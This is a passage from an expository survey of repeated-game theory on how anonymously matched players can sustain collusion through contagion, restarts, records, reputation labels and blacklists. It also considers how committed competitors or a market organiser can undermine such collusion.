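The argument relies on an additional competitor doing less damage when there are already many. Adding one competitor to k others changes a player's future only in rounds when the player meets someone whom the extra competitor has affected, directly or through others, and whom the first k would not have reached by then. The larger k is, the fewer such people there are. A player deciding whether to start a contagion therefore has more to lose from competing than one who knows that a contagion has already begun.

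Suppose the punishment is just severe enough to make a player indifferent between colluding and being the first to cheat. A victim of cheating then strictly prefers to compete. Competing against a colluder still gains the victim g, but it harms the victim's future payoffs less than it would have before the contagion began. Against a competitor, the victim would lose ℓ by colluding and would not slow the contagion. The remaining step is to find a way to adjust the severity.

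A public random signal can end the punishment. After each round, everyone sees the same random number. If it is high enough, all players ignore the past and collude again; otherwise, with probability h, the contagion continues. A cheater then suffers the consequences t rounds later only if no restart has occurred by then, so the discount factor for the punishment is δh instead of δ.

In a group of 14 with g = 1, contagion is just enough to deter cheating when the discount factor is about 0.81. If the actual δ is 0.99, a restart probability of about 18 percent per round lowers δh to about 0.81. As δ approaches 1, the average wait for a restart stays between five and six rounds. Patient players lose little from a contagion that ends so soon, whereas in Kandori's version it would end collusion permanently.

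Restarts make cheating more attractive because the cheater may be forgiven, but they also make victims more willing to punish. Camera and Gioffré show that restarts still allow deterrence as long as δh is above the lowest δ that deters cheating without them. Players therefore need no more patience with restarts than they do under plain contagion. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, every student's screen showed the number that determined whether the game continued, which could have served as the signal.

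Ellison's other repair works without a signal, as long as the players share a count of rounds. They treat the game as K separate games, or threads, and rotate through them. With K = 20, the first thread consists of rounds 1, 21, 41 and so on, and the second of rounds 2, 22, 42 and so on. A player whose opponent competes in one thread then competes in later rounds of that thread only, and continues to collude in the other 19.

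Since consecutive rounds of a thread are K rounds apart, the discount factor within it is δ^K. With δ = 0.99 and K = 20, this is 0.82, just above the threshold for a group of 14. Pei explains why a suitable K always exists if players are patient enough. In a range of discount factors starting at the threshold, nobody wants to cheat first but every victim wants to punish. When δ is close enough to 1, its powers decrease so gradually that one of them must be in this range.

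Either repair is enough to prove Ellison's theorem that, for every g, ℓ and N, sufficiently patient players can always collude in a sequential equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they never learn whom they face. Wolitzky considers the realism of both devices debatable. Threads in particular require every player to keep 20 separate memories and to know which one applies today. The theorem shows that random matching cannot guarantee competition among strangers, but it doesn't show that strangers will reach such an equilibrium. Experiments can test whether people actually follow contagion strategies.

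### Groups larger than two

Many encounters involve more than two players, such as an auction with six bidders. Duffy and Xie study a population of N players who split at random into groups of n each round. Each player observes everyone in their group and follows the contagion strategy after seeing anyone compete.

In their game, competing always earns a player α more than colluding, whatever the others do. Full collusion pays 1 and full competition pays α, regardless of group size. When n = 2, a value of α = 0.5 corresponds to g = ℓ = 1. The contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium if α is low enough to deter cheating but high enough to make victims punish. For 12 players and δ = 0.9, the limits are:

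| Group size n | Lowest α at which victims punish | Highest α at which nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both limits move in the colluders' favour as groups grow. A cheater in a group of six immediately turns the other five into competitors, each of whom may turn five more in the next round. The punishment therefore arrives sooner, and a single victim can do little to slow it by continuing to collude. When the group includes the whole population, everyone sees everything and the upper limit is δ, as for a fixed pair.

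Duffy and Xie find that both limits improve steadily with group size only when players are patient enough, with δ above about 0.5. At δ = 0.3, for example, going from pairs to groups of three raises the lowest α at which victims punish from 0.039 to 0.040. The results are similar if the population grows with the groups, so that the number of groups stays the same.

Larger groups spread the punishment faster, but in many auctions they also give each bidder more reason to cheat, so fewer bidders do not necessarily mean more competition. Duffy and Xie hold the temptation α constant as the group grows, which is the right way to isolate the speed of contagion but describes many auctions poorly. If n bidders share the profit from a contract equally, one who undercuts the others can take nearly all of it, so the temptation is about n−1 times the colluder's share. Even if every bidder sees everything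 the others do, collusion then requires a δ of at least (n−1)/n, which is 0.5 for two bidders and 0.92 for twelve.

Observing other groups speeds up contagion without this offsetting effect. Camera and Gioffré let each player observe the actions of their partner and some randomly selected others. Observing more actions lowers both the patience players need to collude and the ℓ needed to make punishment credible. An organiser who pairs players at random but lets them watch other pairs therefore loses some of the protection against collusion.

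### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim who punishes at least gains something immediately, because competing is always the better action within a single round. In other games, punishing a stranger can be costly both now and later. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, illustrate this with a game between sellers and buyers. Each round pairs every seller with a random buyer, and neither knows the other's identity. The seller's payoff comes first:

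| | Buyer chooses high-priced product | Buyer chooses low-priced product |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller makes high effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Seller makes low effort** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A seller always does better in a single round by making low effort. A buyer prefers the high-priced product if the seller makes high effort and the low-priced one otherwise. If they play only once, the seller makes low effort and the buyer chooses the low-priced product.

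Suppose that players try to sustain the top left outcome through plain contagion, and that a seller cheats a buyer in the first round. With M sellers, the buyer meets an honest one in the second round with probability (M−1)/M. Choosing the high-priced product again is worth (2M−3)/M on average, and switching to the low-priced one is worth (M−1)/M. With ten sellers, these values are 1.7 and 0.9. Switching would also turn an honest seller into a dishonest one, which could only hurt the buyer later. The buyer therefore refuses to punish whenever there are more than two sellers, however patient the players are.

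Deb and González-Díaz solve the problem by delaying the punishment until victims believe that cheating is already widespread. Play begins with two trust-building phases:

- **Phase 1:** Sellers make high effort and buyers choose the high-priced product. A buyer who is cheated carries on as if nothing had happened until the phase ends.
- **Phase 2:** Sellers make low effort, but buyers still choose the high-priced product and accept the loss. Buyers who saw cheating in phase 1 now switch to the low-priced one.
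- **Phase 3:** Both sides return to high effort and the high-priced product for good. Anyone who observes a deviation in phase 2 or 3 responds by permanently playing the bad outcome.

A seller who cheats in the first round knows punishment will come after phase 1 regardless, so the best response is to keep cheating until then. If phase 1 is long, that seller will probably have cheated every buyer by the end of it. A cheated buyer can work this out, and so expects most other buyers to start punishing at the same time. Buying the high-priced product would no longer preserve cooperation in the community, so the buyer might as well punish too.

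Phase 2 covers an unlikely case. A buyer who meets a cheating seller in every round of phase 1 may realise that it was the same seller each time and that nobody else knows. But the seller doesn't know this and will spread the contagion in phase 3. Since the buyer can't prevent that, the buyer does better to take the short-run gain from choosing the low-priced product during phase 2. For patient players, the losses from the first two phases are negligible compared with the payoffs from the endless third phase.

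The method works for any game in which the bad outcome is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by departing from it alone, and there is some pair of actions from which exactly one player wants to deviate. The strategies don't have to be adjusted to the exact discount factor, as they do in the restart scheme. They do require a minimum population, because a buyer in a very small one could still hope to stop the contagion. Players must also be more patient in a larger population.

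A weakness is that anyone who sees cheating for the first time, even thousands of rounds into the game, has to believe that it began in round 1 and has been spreading ever since. Deb and González-Díaz obtain this belief by treating early mistakes as infinitely more likely than late ones. Sequential equilibrium permits this assumption, but a real buyer might just as well think that the seller in front of them was the first to cheat.

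### A folk theorem for strangers

Later work removed most of the remaining restrictions on the game. *Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games* (Deb, Gonzalez-Diaz and Renault) established folk theorems for general games and any number of separate communities. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) then proved a full folk theorem for discounted games, requiring only that the set of possible payoffs is not degenerate. Players need no records, conversation or public random signal, and the matching need not be uniform.

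The theorem covers unequal arrangements as well as universal collusion. Suppose 14 players agree that one of them may compete for a long block of rounds while the others collude. Each colluder then has a 1 in 13 chance of meeting the competitor in any round, and expects to do so 10 times in 130 rounds. If someone else also competes throughout, each remaining colluder meets competitors about 20 times. Although nobody knows whom they met, the group can detect the extra competitor statistically and punish the deviation later. A ring of anonymous firms could in principle use such a scheme to let one member earn more than the rest.

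Anonymity still rules out some arrangements. All players can collude with the favoured member, but they cannot collude with everyone except that member, because they don't know when they are facing that member. The strategies behind the full theorem are far more complicated than contagion, and Wolitzky suggests that results of this kind may look too good to be true. Like the original folk theorem, this one holds the population fixed while δ approaches 1. It also assumes that everyone is willing to follow the plan. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that in a large population even a small share of committed competitors makes anonymous collusion impossible.

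## Errors and players who never collude

Contagion deters cheating because one act of competition eventually spreads to everyone, but an accidental act spreads just as far as a deliberate one. Suppose each of 1,000 players competes by mistake once in a thousand moves. The chance of a round without a mistake is then 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The first mistake will probably come in the first or second round, and under plain contagion nobody will be colluding about 14 rounds after that. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, quote Kandori's own suspicion that this fragility may be the main reason such norms are rare.

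### Rare mistakes

Ellison replied in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* that a modified contagion strategy survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. The public restarts that make victims willing to punish also end contagions that begin by mistake. In the earlier example of 14 players with δ = 0.99, a contagion lasts between five and six rounds. At one mistake per thousand moves, someone makes a mistake about once every 72 rounds, and the group spends about 7 percent of its time in contagion. At one mistake per ten thousand, the share falls below 1 percent.

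The argument holds N fixed and lets the error rate shrink towards zero. Wolitzky points out that it does not apply if the population grows while the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same, let alone if each player's error rate stays the same.

In the population of 1,000, a punishment has to last longer to reach enough players, so at δ = 0.99 restarts can come only about every 16 rounds. At a rate of one mistake per thousand moves, about one player makes a mistake each round, and competition spreads to half of the population within about nine rounds of each restart. Deterrence is also weaker, because a player who cheats only adds one competitor to a contagion that would have started within a round or two anyway. For the larger population to lose as little time to contagion as the group of 14, its members would have to make mistakes about 200 times less often.

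It is less clear how patient players must be to collude in a large population with a fixed error rate. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that contagion breaks down in this case, but they leave open whether another strategy could work.

### Contagion that tolerates failures

Players can also respond to noise by punishing less often. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a population so large that chance averages out. An encounter succeeds with probability p if both partners collude and always fails otherwise, so a failure can result from cheating or bad luck. Players see their partner's whole history of successes and failures, far more than anonymous strangers know.

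Under tolerant contagion, a colluder who experiences a failed encounter becomes a permanent competitor only with probability φ. Colluders compete when they meet a competitor. These encounters always fail, so they may turn the colluders into competitors too. Newcomers, who start as colluders, replace the players who leave.

Let μ be the share of colluders and γ a player's probability of surviving to the next round, which plays the role of δ. Both partners collude in a share μ² of all encounters, so μ² is also the average payoff. Cheating a colluder gains g and raises the probability of failure by p. The punishment therefore deters cheating if

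g ≤ [γ/(1−γ)] · pφμ².

The population is stable when as many competitors leave as colluders turn into competitors, which gives (1−γ)(1−μ) = γφμ(1−pμ). Choosing the smallest φ that deters cheating and combining the two conditions leaves

**pμ(1−μ) = g(1−pμ)**.

The larger solution for μ gives the highest possible level of collusion, and if there is no solution, nobody colludes. A fixed pair that faces the same noise can earn 1 − g(1−p)/p per round. With p = 0.9, the best average payoffs are:

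| Temptation g | Large population | Fixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

Collusion in the large population ends abruptly at a temptation of about 0.52. At g = 1, as in the Pittsburgh game, any noise rules it out. Extra patience does not help, because γ drops out of the equation once it is high enough for the scheme to work. The large population does worse than a fixed pair because bad luck hurts both the players who experience it and the colluders who meet them later, while in a fixed pair it hurts only the two partners.

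Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are relatively good at supporting low-stakes relationships, assuming that the temptation to defect grows faster than the gains from cooperation as the stakes rise. They call this assumption standard but know of no direct evidence for it. If it holds for bidding rings, random matching is most effective against collusion on large contracts, where undercutting the ring once is most profitable.

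The numbers also depend on a restriction that Fudenberg and Wolitzky call coordination-proofness, under which two partners never settle on an outcome that is worse for both when a better one is also an equilibrium between them. Without this restriction, colluders could keep colluding with a player who has had a failure, while two such players would compete with each other. If g is small enough, this scheme stops the contagion and does as well as a fixed pair. But it is hard to believe, because those two players would have to forgo an agreement that would benefit them both.

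Letting players refuse an encounter is a more practical way to stop contagion. Colluders can then avoid known competitors without suffering a failure themselves, and the best average payoff rises to the square of the fixed-pair payoff. At g = 1 and p = 0.9, it rises from 0 to 0.79. An organiser who lets participants refuse partners may therefore undo much of the benefit of random matching.

### One more competitor among many

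Restarts are useless against a player who competes in every round, rather than once by mistake, because that player begins a new contagion as soon as the old one ends. Ellison acknowledged that a single "crazy" player of this kind would defeat contagion strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that no other strategy does better in a large anonymous population.

In the simplest version of the theorem, each player is a committed competitor with some fixed probability, independently of the others. The remaining players are rational, meaning they maximise their own discounted payoffs. As N grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0, the payoff from mutual competition. This holds for any δ, including values so close to 1 that every pair meets often.

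The proof is short in the Pittsburgh game, where g = ℓ = 1. Colluding lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. If rational players collude in a fraction a of their encounters, they earn 2a − a = a on average when they meet each other. A committed competitor who meets them earns 2a on average, because it never colludes and so doesn't lose the a. Committed competitors therefore earn at least twice as much as rational players in the same population.

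Suppose a rational player competes in every round. If there are n committed competitors, everyone else experiences what they would if there were n+1, so the deviator earns what a committed competitor earns in a population with n+1 of them.

The only possible deterrent is that rational players might collude less when there are n+1 competitors than when there are n. But nobody knows n in advance, and adding 1 to an uncertain number may hardly change its distribution. Let Δ be the most that the extra competitor can change the probability of any statement about the number, such as "there are more than 50". Let U be the average payoff of rational players. Since this payoff lies between 0 and 1, one more competitor can reduce it by at most Δ, so the deviator earns at least 2(U−Δ). In equilibrium, deviating cannot earn more than U, so U ≥ 2(U−Δ), which gives **U ≤ 2Δ**.

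For other payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky derive the general bound

**U ≤ Δ · (1+g)/min(g, ℓ)**.

If types are independent, Δ is simply the probability of the most likely number of committed competitors among the other players. With 5 percent committed competitors and the Pittsburgh payoffs, the results are:

| Population | Expected number of committed competitors | Shift Δ | Highest possible average payoff |
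|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Suppose 1,000 players agree to collude unless they detect more than 50 competitors. A rational player who always competes ends collusion only if exactly 50 of the others are committed to competing, which has a probability of about 5.8 percent. If fewer are committed, collusion continues and the player profits from it. If more are, collusion would have ended anyway. Spreading the response over several thresholds does not help, because collusion can fall from its highest level to zero only once.

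The bound shrinks slowly, with the square root of N, and it is weak when the temptation is small. With g = ℓ = 0.1, the factor in front of Δ is 11 instead of 2. The bound then caps the payoff at 0.64 among 1,000 players and rules out nothing among 100. Random matching with a few committed competitors is again least reliable when the temptation is small.

By the theorem, collusion also fails when everyone observes every past action, as long as players cannot tell whom they are facing when they act. Players may then know exactly who competes instead of colluding, but they can punish those players only by competing with everyone.

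Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the argument to firms that choose how much to produce for a common market. With linear demand, total industry profits approach zero as the number of firms grows, however patient the firms are. The committed firms produce the quantity they would produce in equilibrium if the market opened only once. These firms may be rational but unaware that the others are trying to collude.

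### When colluders can predict the number

The theorem depends more on uncertainty about the number of committed competitors than on that number being large. If everyone knew that exactly 50 of 1,000 players were committed, players would eventually detect a 51st competitor, even without knowing who it was. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that sufficiently patient players could then collude almost as if the committed players only caused a fixed loss, though they have not proved it. Each rational player would earn about 1 − n(1+ℓ)/(N−1), which is 0.90 in this case. If each player is instead committed with an independent probability of 5 percent, the expected number is still 50, but the highest possible payoff is 0.12.

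The distribution must also be smooth, so that neighbouring numbers have similar probabilities. If the players knew only that the number was even, one deviator would make it odd. The shift Δ would then be 1, and the bound would be trivial. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this example artificial, but it shows that a wide range of possible numbers is not enough. Types can be correlated, for instance because a whole region has an aggressive pricing culture, as long as the distribution of the total remains smooth.

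A very small number of committed competitors provides less protection. If a large population contains one on average, Δ is about 1/e, or 0.37, and the bound in the Pittsburgh game is 0.74. When the expected number n̄ is larger, Δ is roughly 1/√(2πn̄) regardless of population size, so it falls to about 0.13 when n̄ is 10.

The result holds if matching is only somewhat uneven. The proof compares players who face the same mix of partners, and this comparison fails if some players meet colluders much more often than others. In the Pittsburgh game, the result holds if no pair is more than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as any other. Firms that bid mostly in their home region would easily exceed that ratio.

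Players who never collude undermine collusion under random matching because the other players have no lasting relationship to protect. They can help collusion when players are free to leave their partners, as in the earlier model with exit.

### Recognisable players

When players can recognise each other, committed competitors are much less of an obstacle to collusion. A rational player loses ℓ the first time they try to collude with one, then competes with that player from then on and keeps colluding with everyone else. Pairwise punishment therefore still works when the same two players meet often enough, that is, when (1−δ)N is small.

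Beyond that point, recognition does not help. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, prove that if each player is committed with a fixed independent probability, average payoffs approach 0 as (1−δ)N becomes large. The conditions under which collusion can survive in a large population are then:

| | All players rational | Some committed competitors |
|---|---|---|
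| **Anonymous players** | (1−δ)·log N is small | None, whatever δ |
| **Recognisable players** | (1−δ)·log N is small | (1−δ)·N is small |

A few players who never collude are therefore enough to remove contagion's great advantage over pairwise punishment. Collective punishment fails for the reason given above, and pairwise punishment is weak when (1−δ)N is large because victims rarely meet offenders again. To sustain collusion in that case, strangers need to know whom to punish.

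Without talk or records, each round a player learns only whether the current partner colluded, so monitoring N players individually takes on the order of N rounds. With 1,000 players and δ = 0.99, a payoff 1,000 rounds away has a weight of 0.00004. At δ = 0.9999 the weight is 0.90, but pairwise punishment works anyway when players are that patient.

Sugaya and Wolitzky use information theory to show that a player cannot learn enough from fewer observations by combining them cleverly. If N people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, majority rule gives each of them the most influence on average, yet a single vote decides the outcome with a probability of only about 1/√N. With t yes-or-no observations, the average influence of one person grows at most in proportion to √(t/N). So until t is a substantial fraction of N, whether a given player is a committed competitor or a colluder has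 almost no effect on what a typical stranger has seen.

The result also holds if players receive a fixed number of extra facts per round, such as the latest actions of ten randomly chosen others, because ten facts are far too few in a population of a million. Gossip can restore collusion because partners can pass on a whole list of names at once.

The theorem describes what happens as (1−δ)N grows without limit and gives no sharp cut-off. Sugaya and Wolitzky add that if N and 1/(1−δ) grow at the same rate, some collusion may survive, though usually not the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem.

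### Retreating into small groups

Anonymous colluders who cannot exclude committed competitors might still avoid them by splitting into smaller groups. If each player has probability ε of being committed, a group of N players contains no committed competitor with probability (1−ε)^N. Under plain contagion, only a group with no committed competitor can collude indefinitely.

The best group size depends on what colluders lose by staying small. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that larger groups offer more opportunities to trade. If these opportunities grow in proportion to N, players want to maximise N(1−ε)^N, and the best size is about 1/ε. If 5 percent of players are committed competitors, the best size is about 20, and 36 percent of groups contain no committed competitor. Even at this size, the other 64 percent eventually stop colluding. The chance that the whole population of 1,000 contains no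 committed competitor is about 5 in 10^23.

More elaborate strategies might allow a group to lose only part of its collusion for each committed competitor. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that the best group size would then be (1+g)/min(g, ℓ) times as large, or about 40 in the Pittsburgh game. In both cases the best size is proportional to 1/ε, so it doubles if committed competitors become half as common. Here even perfectly patient players benefit from keeping the group small, whereas the usual explanation for small circles of trust is that people are too impatient to cooperate with those they rarely meet.

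The assumption about trade fits villages and markets better than bidding rings. If a ring earns as much per encounter with two members as with twenty, a smaller ring is better, and a pair has a 90 percent chance of avoiding committed competitors.

Colluders can retreat in this way only if they can influence whom they meet. An organiser can prevent this by drawing partners from the whole population, but first dividing the population by region or product may separate some colluders from committed competitors. Splitting 1,000 suppliers into 50 regional pools of 20 would leave about 18 pools without a committed competitor, and contagion could succeed in those pools.

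### Adding competitors on purpose

The theorem suggests that an operator who controls the matching could prevent collusion by adding a random number of players who always compete, instead of relying on such players to join on their own. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not draw this inference.

How the operator chooses the number of players who always compete matters more than how large that number is. Suppose the population has 1,000 places and the operator fills an average of 50 with such players. If the operator always adds exactly 50 and the others know this, the others might still earn about 0.90. They can earn at most 0.12 if the operator instead gives each place an independent 5 percent chance of being filled by a player who always competes. If the operator draws the total from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely, Δ is only about 0.010 and the limit falls to about 0.02. All three methods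 add the same number of these players on average, but the last makes their number much harder to predict.

The operator must keep the number of added competitors secret at the start, but it doesn't matter if the players work it out later, because a rational player who competes from the first round will be included in whatever count the others arrive at. The operator must also prevent players from telling the added competitors apart from the rest, because the rational players could then ignore them and watch for anyone else who competes.

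The method works best when players are anonymous and the temptation is large. With g = ℓ = 0.1, the limit in the last example rises from 0.02 to about 0.11. If players recognise each other and meet often, they can compete with the added players and keep colluding among themselves. An operator would then first have to hide identities or make the same two players meet less often.

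## Records, talk and published statistics that bring reputation back

Pairwise punishment and contagion both depend on the cheater meeting someone affected by the cheating, directly or through others. Records remove this requirement because any stranger who can look up a cheater's past can punish them.

Suppose a record shows who has ever cheated, and every new partner competes with those players instead of colluding. A cheater then gains g once and loses 1 in every later round, so collusion survives if g ≤ δ/(1−δ). This is the same condition as for a fixed pair, and it doesn't depend on the number of players, N. With 1,000 players and g = 1, the lowest δ that sustains collusion is 0.999 under pairwise punishment, 0.93 under contagion and 0.5 with the record.

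A stranger who punishes a cheater does so by competing. If the next partner cannot tell this apart from cheating, the stranger risks being punished in turn and may prefer not to act. Much therefore depends on what the record contains. Theorists usually study this in a population so large that no two players ever meet again and contagion never gets back to the person who started it. Only information about the partner can then support collusion.

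### The partner's last action

Suppose players see only what their new partner did in the previous round. In the Pittsburgh game, where g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, they can sustain collusion in a population of any size by always colluding with a partner who colluded in that round and competing with probability 5/9 against one who competed.

A player who competes today gains 1. The next partner then competes with probability 5/9, which lowers the player's payoff by 2. The expected loss is 10/9, or 1 after discounting. This equals the gain, so players are willing both to collude and to punish exactly as often as the rule requires. For other games with g = ℓ, the probability of punishment has to be g/(δ(1+g)). This is at most 1 if δ ≥ g/(1+g), the same requirement as for a fixed pair.

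*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) gives a general construction of this kind of equilibrium for players who can see their partners' past actions but not the actions of those partners' earlier opponents. Players ignore their own past and are indifferent between the two actions after every history. The construction still works when the choice of actions is noisy, and even if g is larger than ℓ.

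Takahashi's result relies on players being indifferent between their two actions, so they gain nothing from looking up a partner's past. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result therefore fails if looking has even an infinitesimal cost, although communication between partners can restore it.

One fact about the partner a player is about to face can help colluders more than many facts about other players. In the previous section, learning the latest actions of ten randomly chosen players did not help colluders in a large population. That theorem excludes information about a player's upcoming partner, and Sugaya and Wolitzky stress that this seemingly small exclusion is very important.

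### A full record of the partner's own actions

A longer list of past actions still doesn't show why a player competed. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record first-order if it depends only on the player's own actions, and give seller ratings on eBay and Amazon Marketplace as examples.

Let V be the value of adding "colluded" rather than "competed" to one's record. With a first-order record, V cannot depend on what the partner did. A player who expects the partner to collude will do the same only if V ≥ g. A player who expects the partner to compete will compete too only if V ≤ ℓ. Both conditions can hold only if g ≤ ℓ. If g > ℓ, a reward large enough to prevent cheating also makes players unwilling to punish, and constant competition is the only strict equilibrium. This result does not apply to Takahashi's equilibrium,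 which is not strict because its players are indifferent between colluding and competing.

Heller and Mohlin (2017) reach the same dividing line by a different argument in *Observations on Cooperation*. In their model, players see k randomly sampled past actions of their partner, and a small share of the population is committed to fixed behaviour of various kinds. A partner who has often competed is therefore likely to compete again. If g > ℓ, competing is most profitable against partners who are likely to collude. Players then have more reason to compete with someone who has usually colluded than with someone who has often competed, so collusion cannot survive.

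If g < ℓ and players see at least two actions, collusion is possible. Everyone colludes after seeing no competition, competes after seeing it twice or more, and competes with some intermediate probability after seeing it once. If players see only one action, g must also be at most 1, because otherwise someone who always competes would find enough forgiving partners to come out ahead.

The Pittsburgh game lies on the line between the two cases, but a simple auction does not. Suppose two firms can each bid high or low for a contract. The lower bid wins, and equal bids give each firm an even chance. If the contract yields a profit of 100 at the high bid and 80 at the low one, each firm expects 50 when both bid high and 40 when both bid low. A firm that undercuts the other gets 80, and the other gets nothing. On the usual scale, g = 3 and ℓ = 4. Every auction of this type has ℓ = g+1, whatever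 the two bids are, so a record of each firm's own bids can be enough to sustain collusion.

Clark and colleagues find that g < ℓ is not always enough to sustain collusion when records contain errors and partners never settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another available equilibrium. Even if errors are rare and players live long, either g must also be small or ℓ must exceed g by a sufficient margin. When the temptation g is large, some players must have records that lead them to collude with everyone, including known competitors. Without these "supercooperators", too many players would end up with records so bad that they always compete.

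Letting players refuse an encounter limits contagion in noisy populations and also makes first-order records much more effective. In Wolitzky's survey, a refusal gives both players a payoff between 0 and 1. Nobody wants to refuse a partner who is about to collude, so a refusal cannot be disguised cheating. Players can therefore refuse anyone who has competed without harming their own records.

These results show only what is possible, and people may not behave that way in practice. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, report experimental evidence that information about partners' past play may not by itself raise cooperation.

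### Records that show the context

A second-order record also depends on what past partners did. On Airbnb, for example, users can look up the feedback that a person's past partners received. Clark and colleagues show that second-order records are enough to sustain collusion in any prisoner's dilemma if players live long enough and errors are rare. Players don't need to know anything about the past partners' own partners.

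This result assumes that the record can summarise a player's whole past. Heller and Mohlin show that a small sample of encounters can be less useful, and that adding context to it sometimes makes collusion harder. Their conditions for a very large population with a few committed players are:

| What a player sees about the new partner | Collusion is possible if |
|---|---|
| One past action | g < ℓ and g ≤ 1 |
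| Two or more past actions | g < ℓ |
| Whether each of two or more past encounters was free of conflict | g < (1+ℓ)/2 |
| Both players' actions in two or more past encounters | g < (1+ℓ)/2 |
| The partner's actions, but only from encounters in which the other player colluded | Always |

An encounter counts as a conflict unless both players colluded. The factor of one half arises because each conflict goes on both players' records. A colluder loses 1+ℓ when a partner competes instead of colluding. To deter a gain of g, a conflict must therefore cause about g/(1+ℓ) retaliations against each player involved. If g/(1+ℓ) is above one half, the two records together cause more than one new conflict. Conflicts then multiply until everyone competes except some of the committed players.

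In the auction example, the condition g < (1+ℓ)/2 becomes g < 2, which holds if the low bid yields less than 75 percent of the profit from the high bid. When firms can undercut each other by a small margin, g is larger and collusion based on a sample of both firms' bids fails, even though a sample of one firm's own bids would be enough to sustain it.

The last type of information in the table works in every case because it leaves out the encounters in which a player may have been punishing someone. Players can then compete with a competitor without damaging their own reputation.

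Less detail also works better in credit records. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) in which lenders see a borrower's last T rounds. A borrower whose only default is T rounds old will have a clean record after the next round, and so has good reason to repay. Lenders will lend to that borrower, which shortens the punishment from T rounds to T−1. The same reasoning then applies to defaults that are T−1 rounds old, and so on until no punishment is left. If lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted in the last T rounds, they cannot tell which defaults are about to expire, and the punishment remains.

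### A label for good standing

Kandori's labels, introduced in the first section, record a judgment of each player instead of a list of past events. A label can be a single bit, "good" or "bad", but the rule that updates it may use both players' actions and both players' current labels. Clark and colleagues call such records interdependent. They are the hardest type to maintain, because one player's correct label can depend on the earlier labels of many others.

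Wolitzky's survey gives a simple rule that doesn't use the partner's label. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, it works like this:

- Everyone starts out as Good.
- A player stays Good as long as both partners choose the same action in every encounter, and otherwise becomes Bad for good.
- Two Good players collude. In every other encounter, both players compete.

A Good player who cheats another Good player gains g today but becomes Bad and loses 1 in every later round. Collusion therefore survives if g ≤ δ/(1−δ). When a Good player meets a Bad one, both compete and the Good player stays Good. If the Good player colluded instead, they would lose ℓ and become Bad, so punishing is in their own interest whatever the relative size of g and ℓ.

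The rule's obvious flaw is that the victim of cheating also becomes Bad. This makes no difference if nobody ever cheats, but it does if players make mistakes. If each action comes out wrong once in a thousand times, and new, Good players replace one percent of the population each round, the share of Good players settles at 83 percent.

A fairer rule marks a player as Bad only for competing against a partner who colluded. It needs the same δ when there are no mistakes, and it raises the share of Good players to 91 percent. A player is still marked Bad for punishing a Bad partner who colludes by mistake. Marking players only for competing against a Good partner avoids this, but raises the share by less than another percentage point. In this example, knowing what the partner did matters far more than knowing the partner's standing.

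Mistakes are much less destructive here than under contagion, because with the fairer label each one damages only one player's reputation. Committed competitors also do little harm, because each can cheat only one Good partner before everyone recognises the label.

### Talk between partners

Players can build up similar information themselves by talking. Without talk, a few committed competitors are enough to prevent collusion among recognisable players when (1−δ)N is large. But Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a folk theorem holds if partners can exchange messages before they act and (1−δ)·log N is small enough.

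In the simplest strategy, each player keeps a blacklist of people they believe have competed against a rational player. When two players meet, they share their lists, update their own, and then collude unless the other person is listed.

A player who keeps cheating creates new victims, each of whom blacklists the cheater and tells others. The cheater's name spreads as fast as competition spreads under contagion, so if everyone is rational, blacklists deter cheating as well as contagion does. But with blacklists, the other players keep colluding with each other, so the population can deal with committed competitors one by one.

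Talk can bring reputation back because players can share a blacklist, which for 1,000 players contains up to 1,000 bits, while an action reveals only one. If players receive K extra bits each round that do not concern their current partner, collusion still fails when (1−δ)N/K is large, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of players. K therefore has to grow with the population for collusion to survive.

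Players gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth about their lists, because nobody appears on their own list and the message doesn't affect how others treat its sender. The equilibrium also assumes that committed competitors do not spread damaging lies. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that their strategies might not remain optimal if those players communicate in other ways. A few players who slander honest colluders might therefore do more harm to a ring than players who only compete.

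Even without slander, blacklists are only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a player in a population of 1,000 comes to believe that only one other person is rational. The two will meet about once in 999 rounds, so each should cheat the other when they do. This situation is extremely unlikely, but players must consider whether others might believe they are in it, and such doubts can make the blacklist system fail. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve the problem with a more complicated strategy. Players first communicate to establish whether enough others are rational, and collude only if they confirm it. If someone fails to learn this and competes, the others can later work out what that person knew and excuse the mistake.

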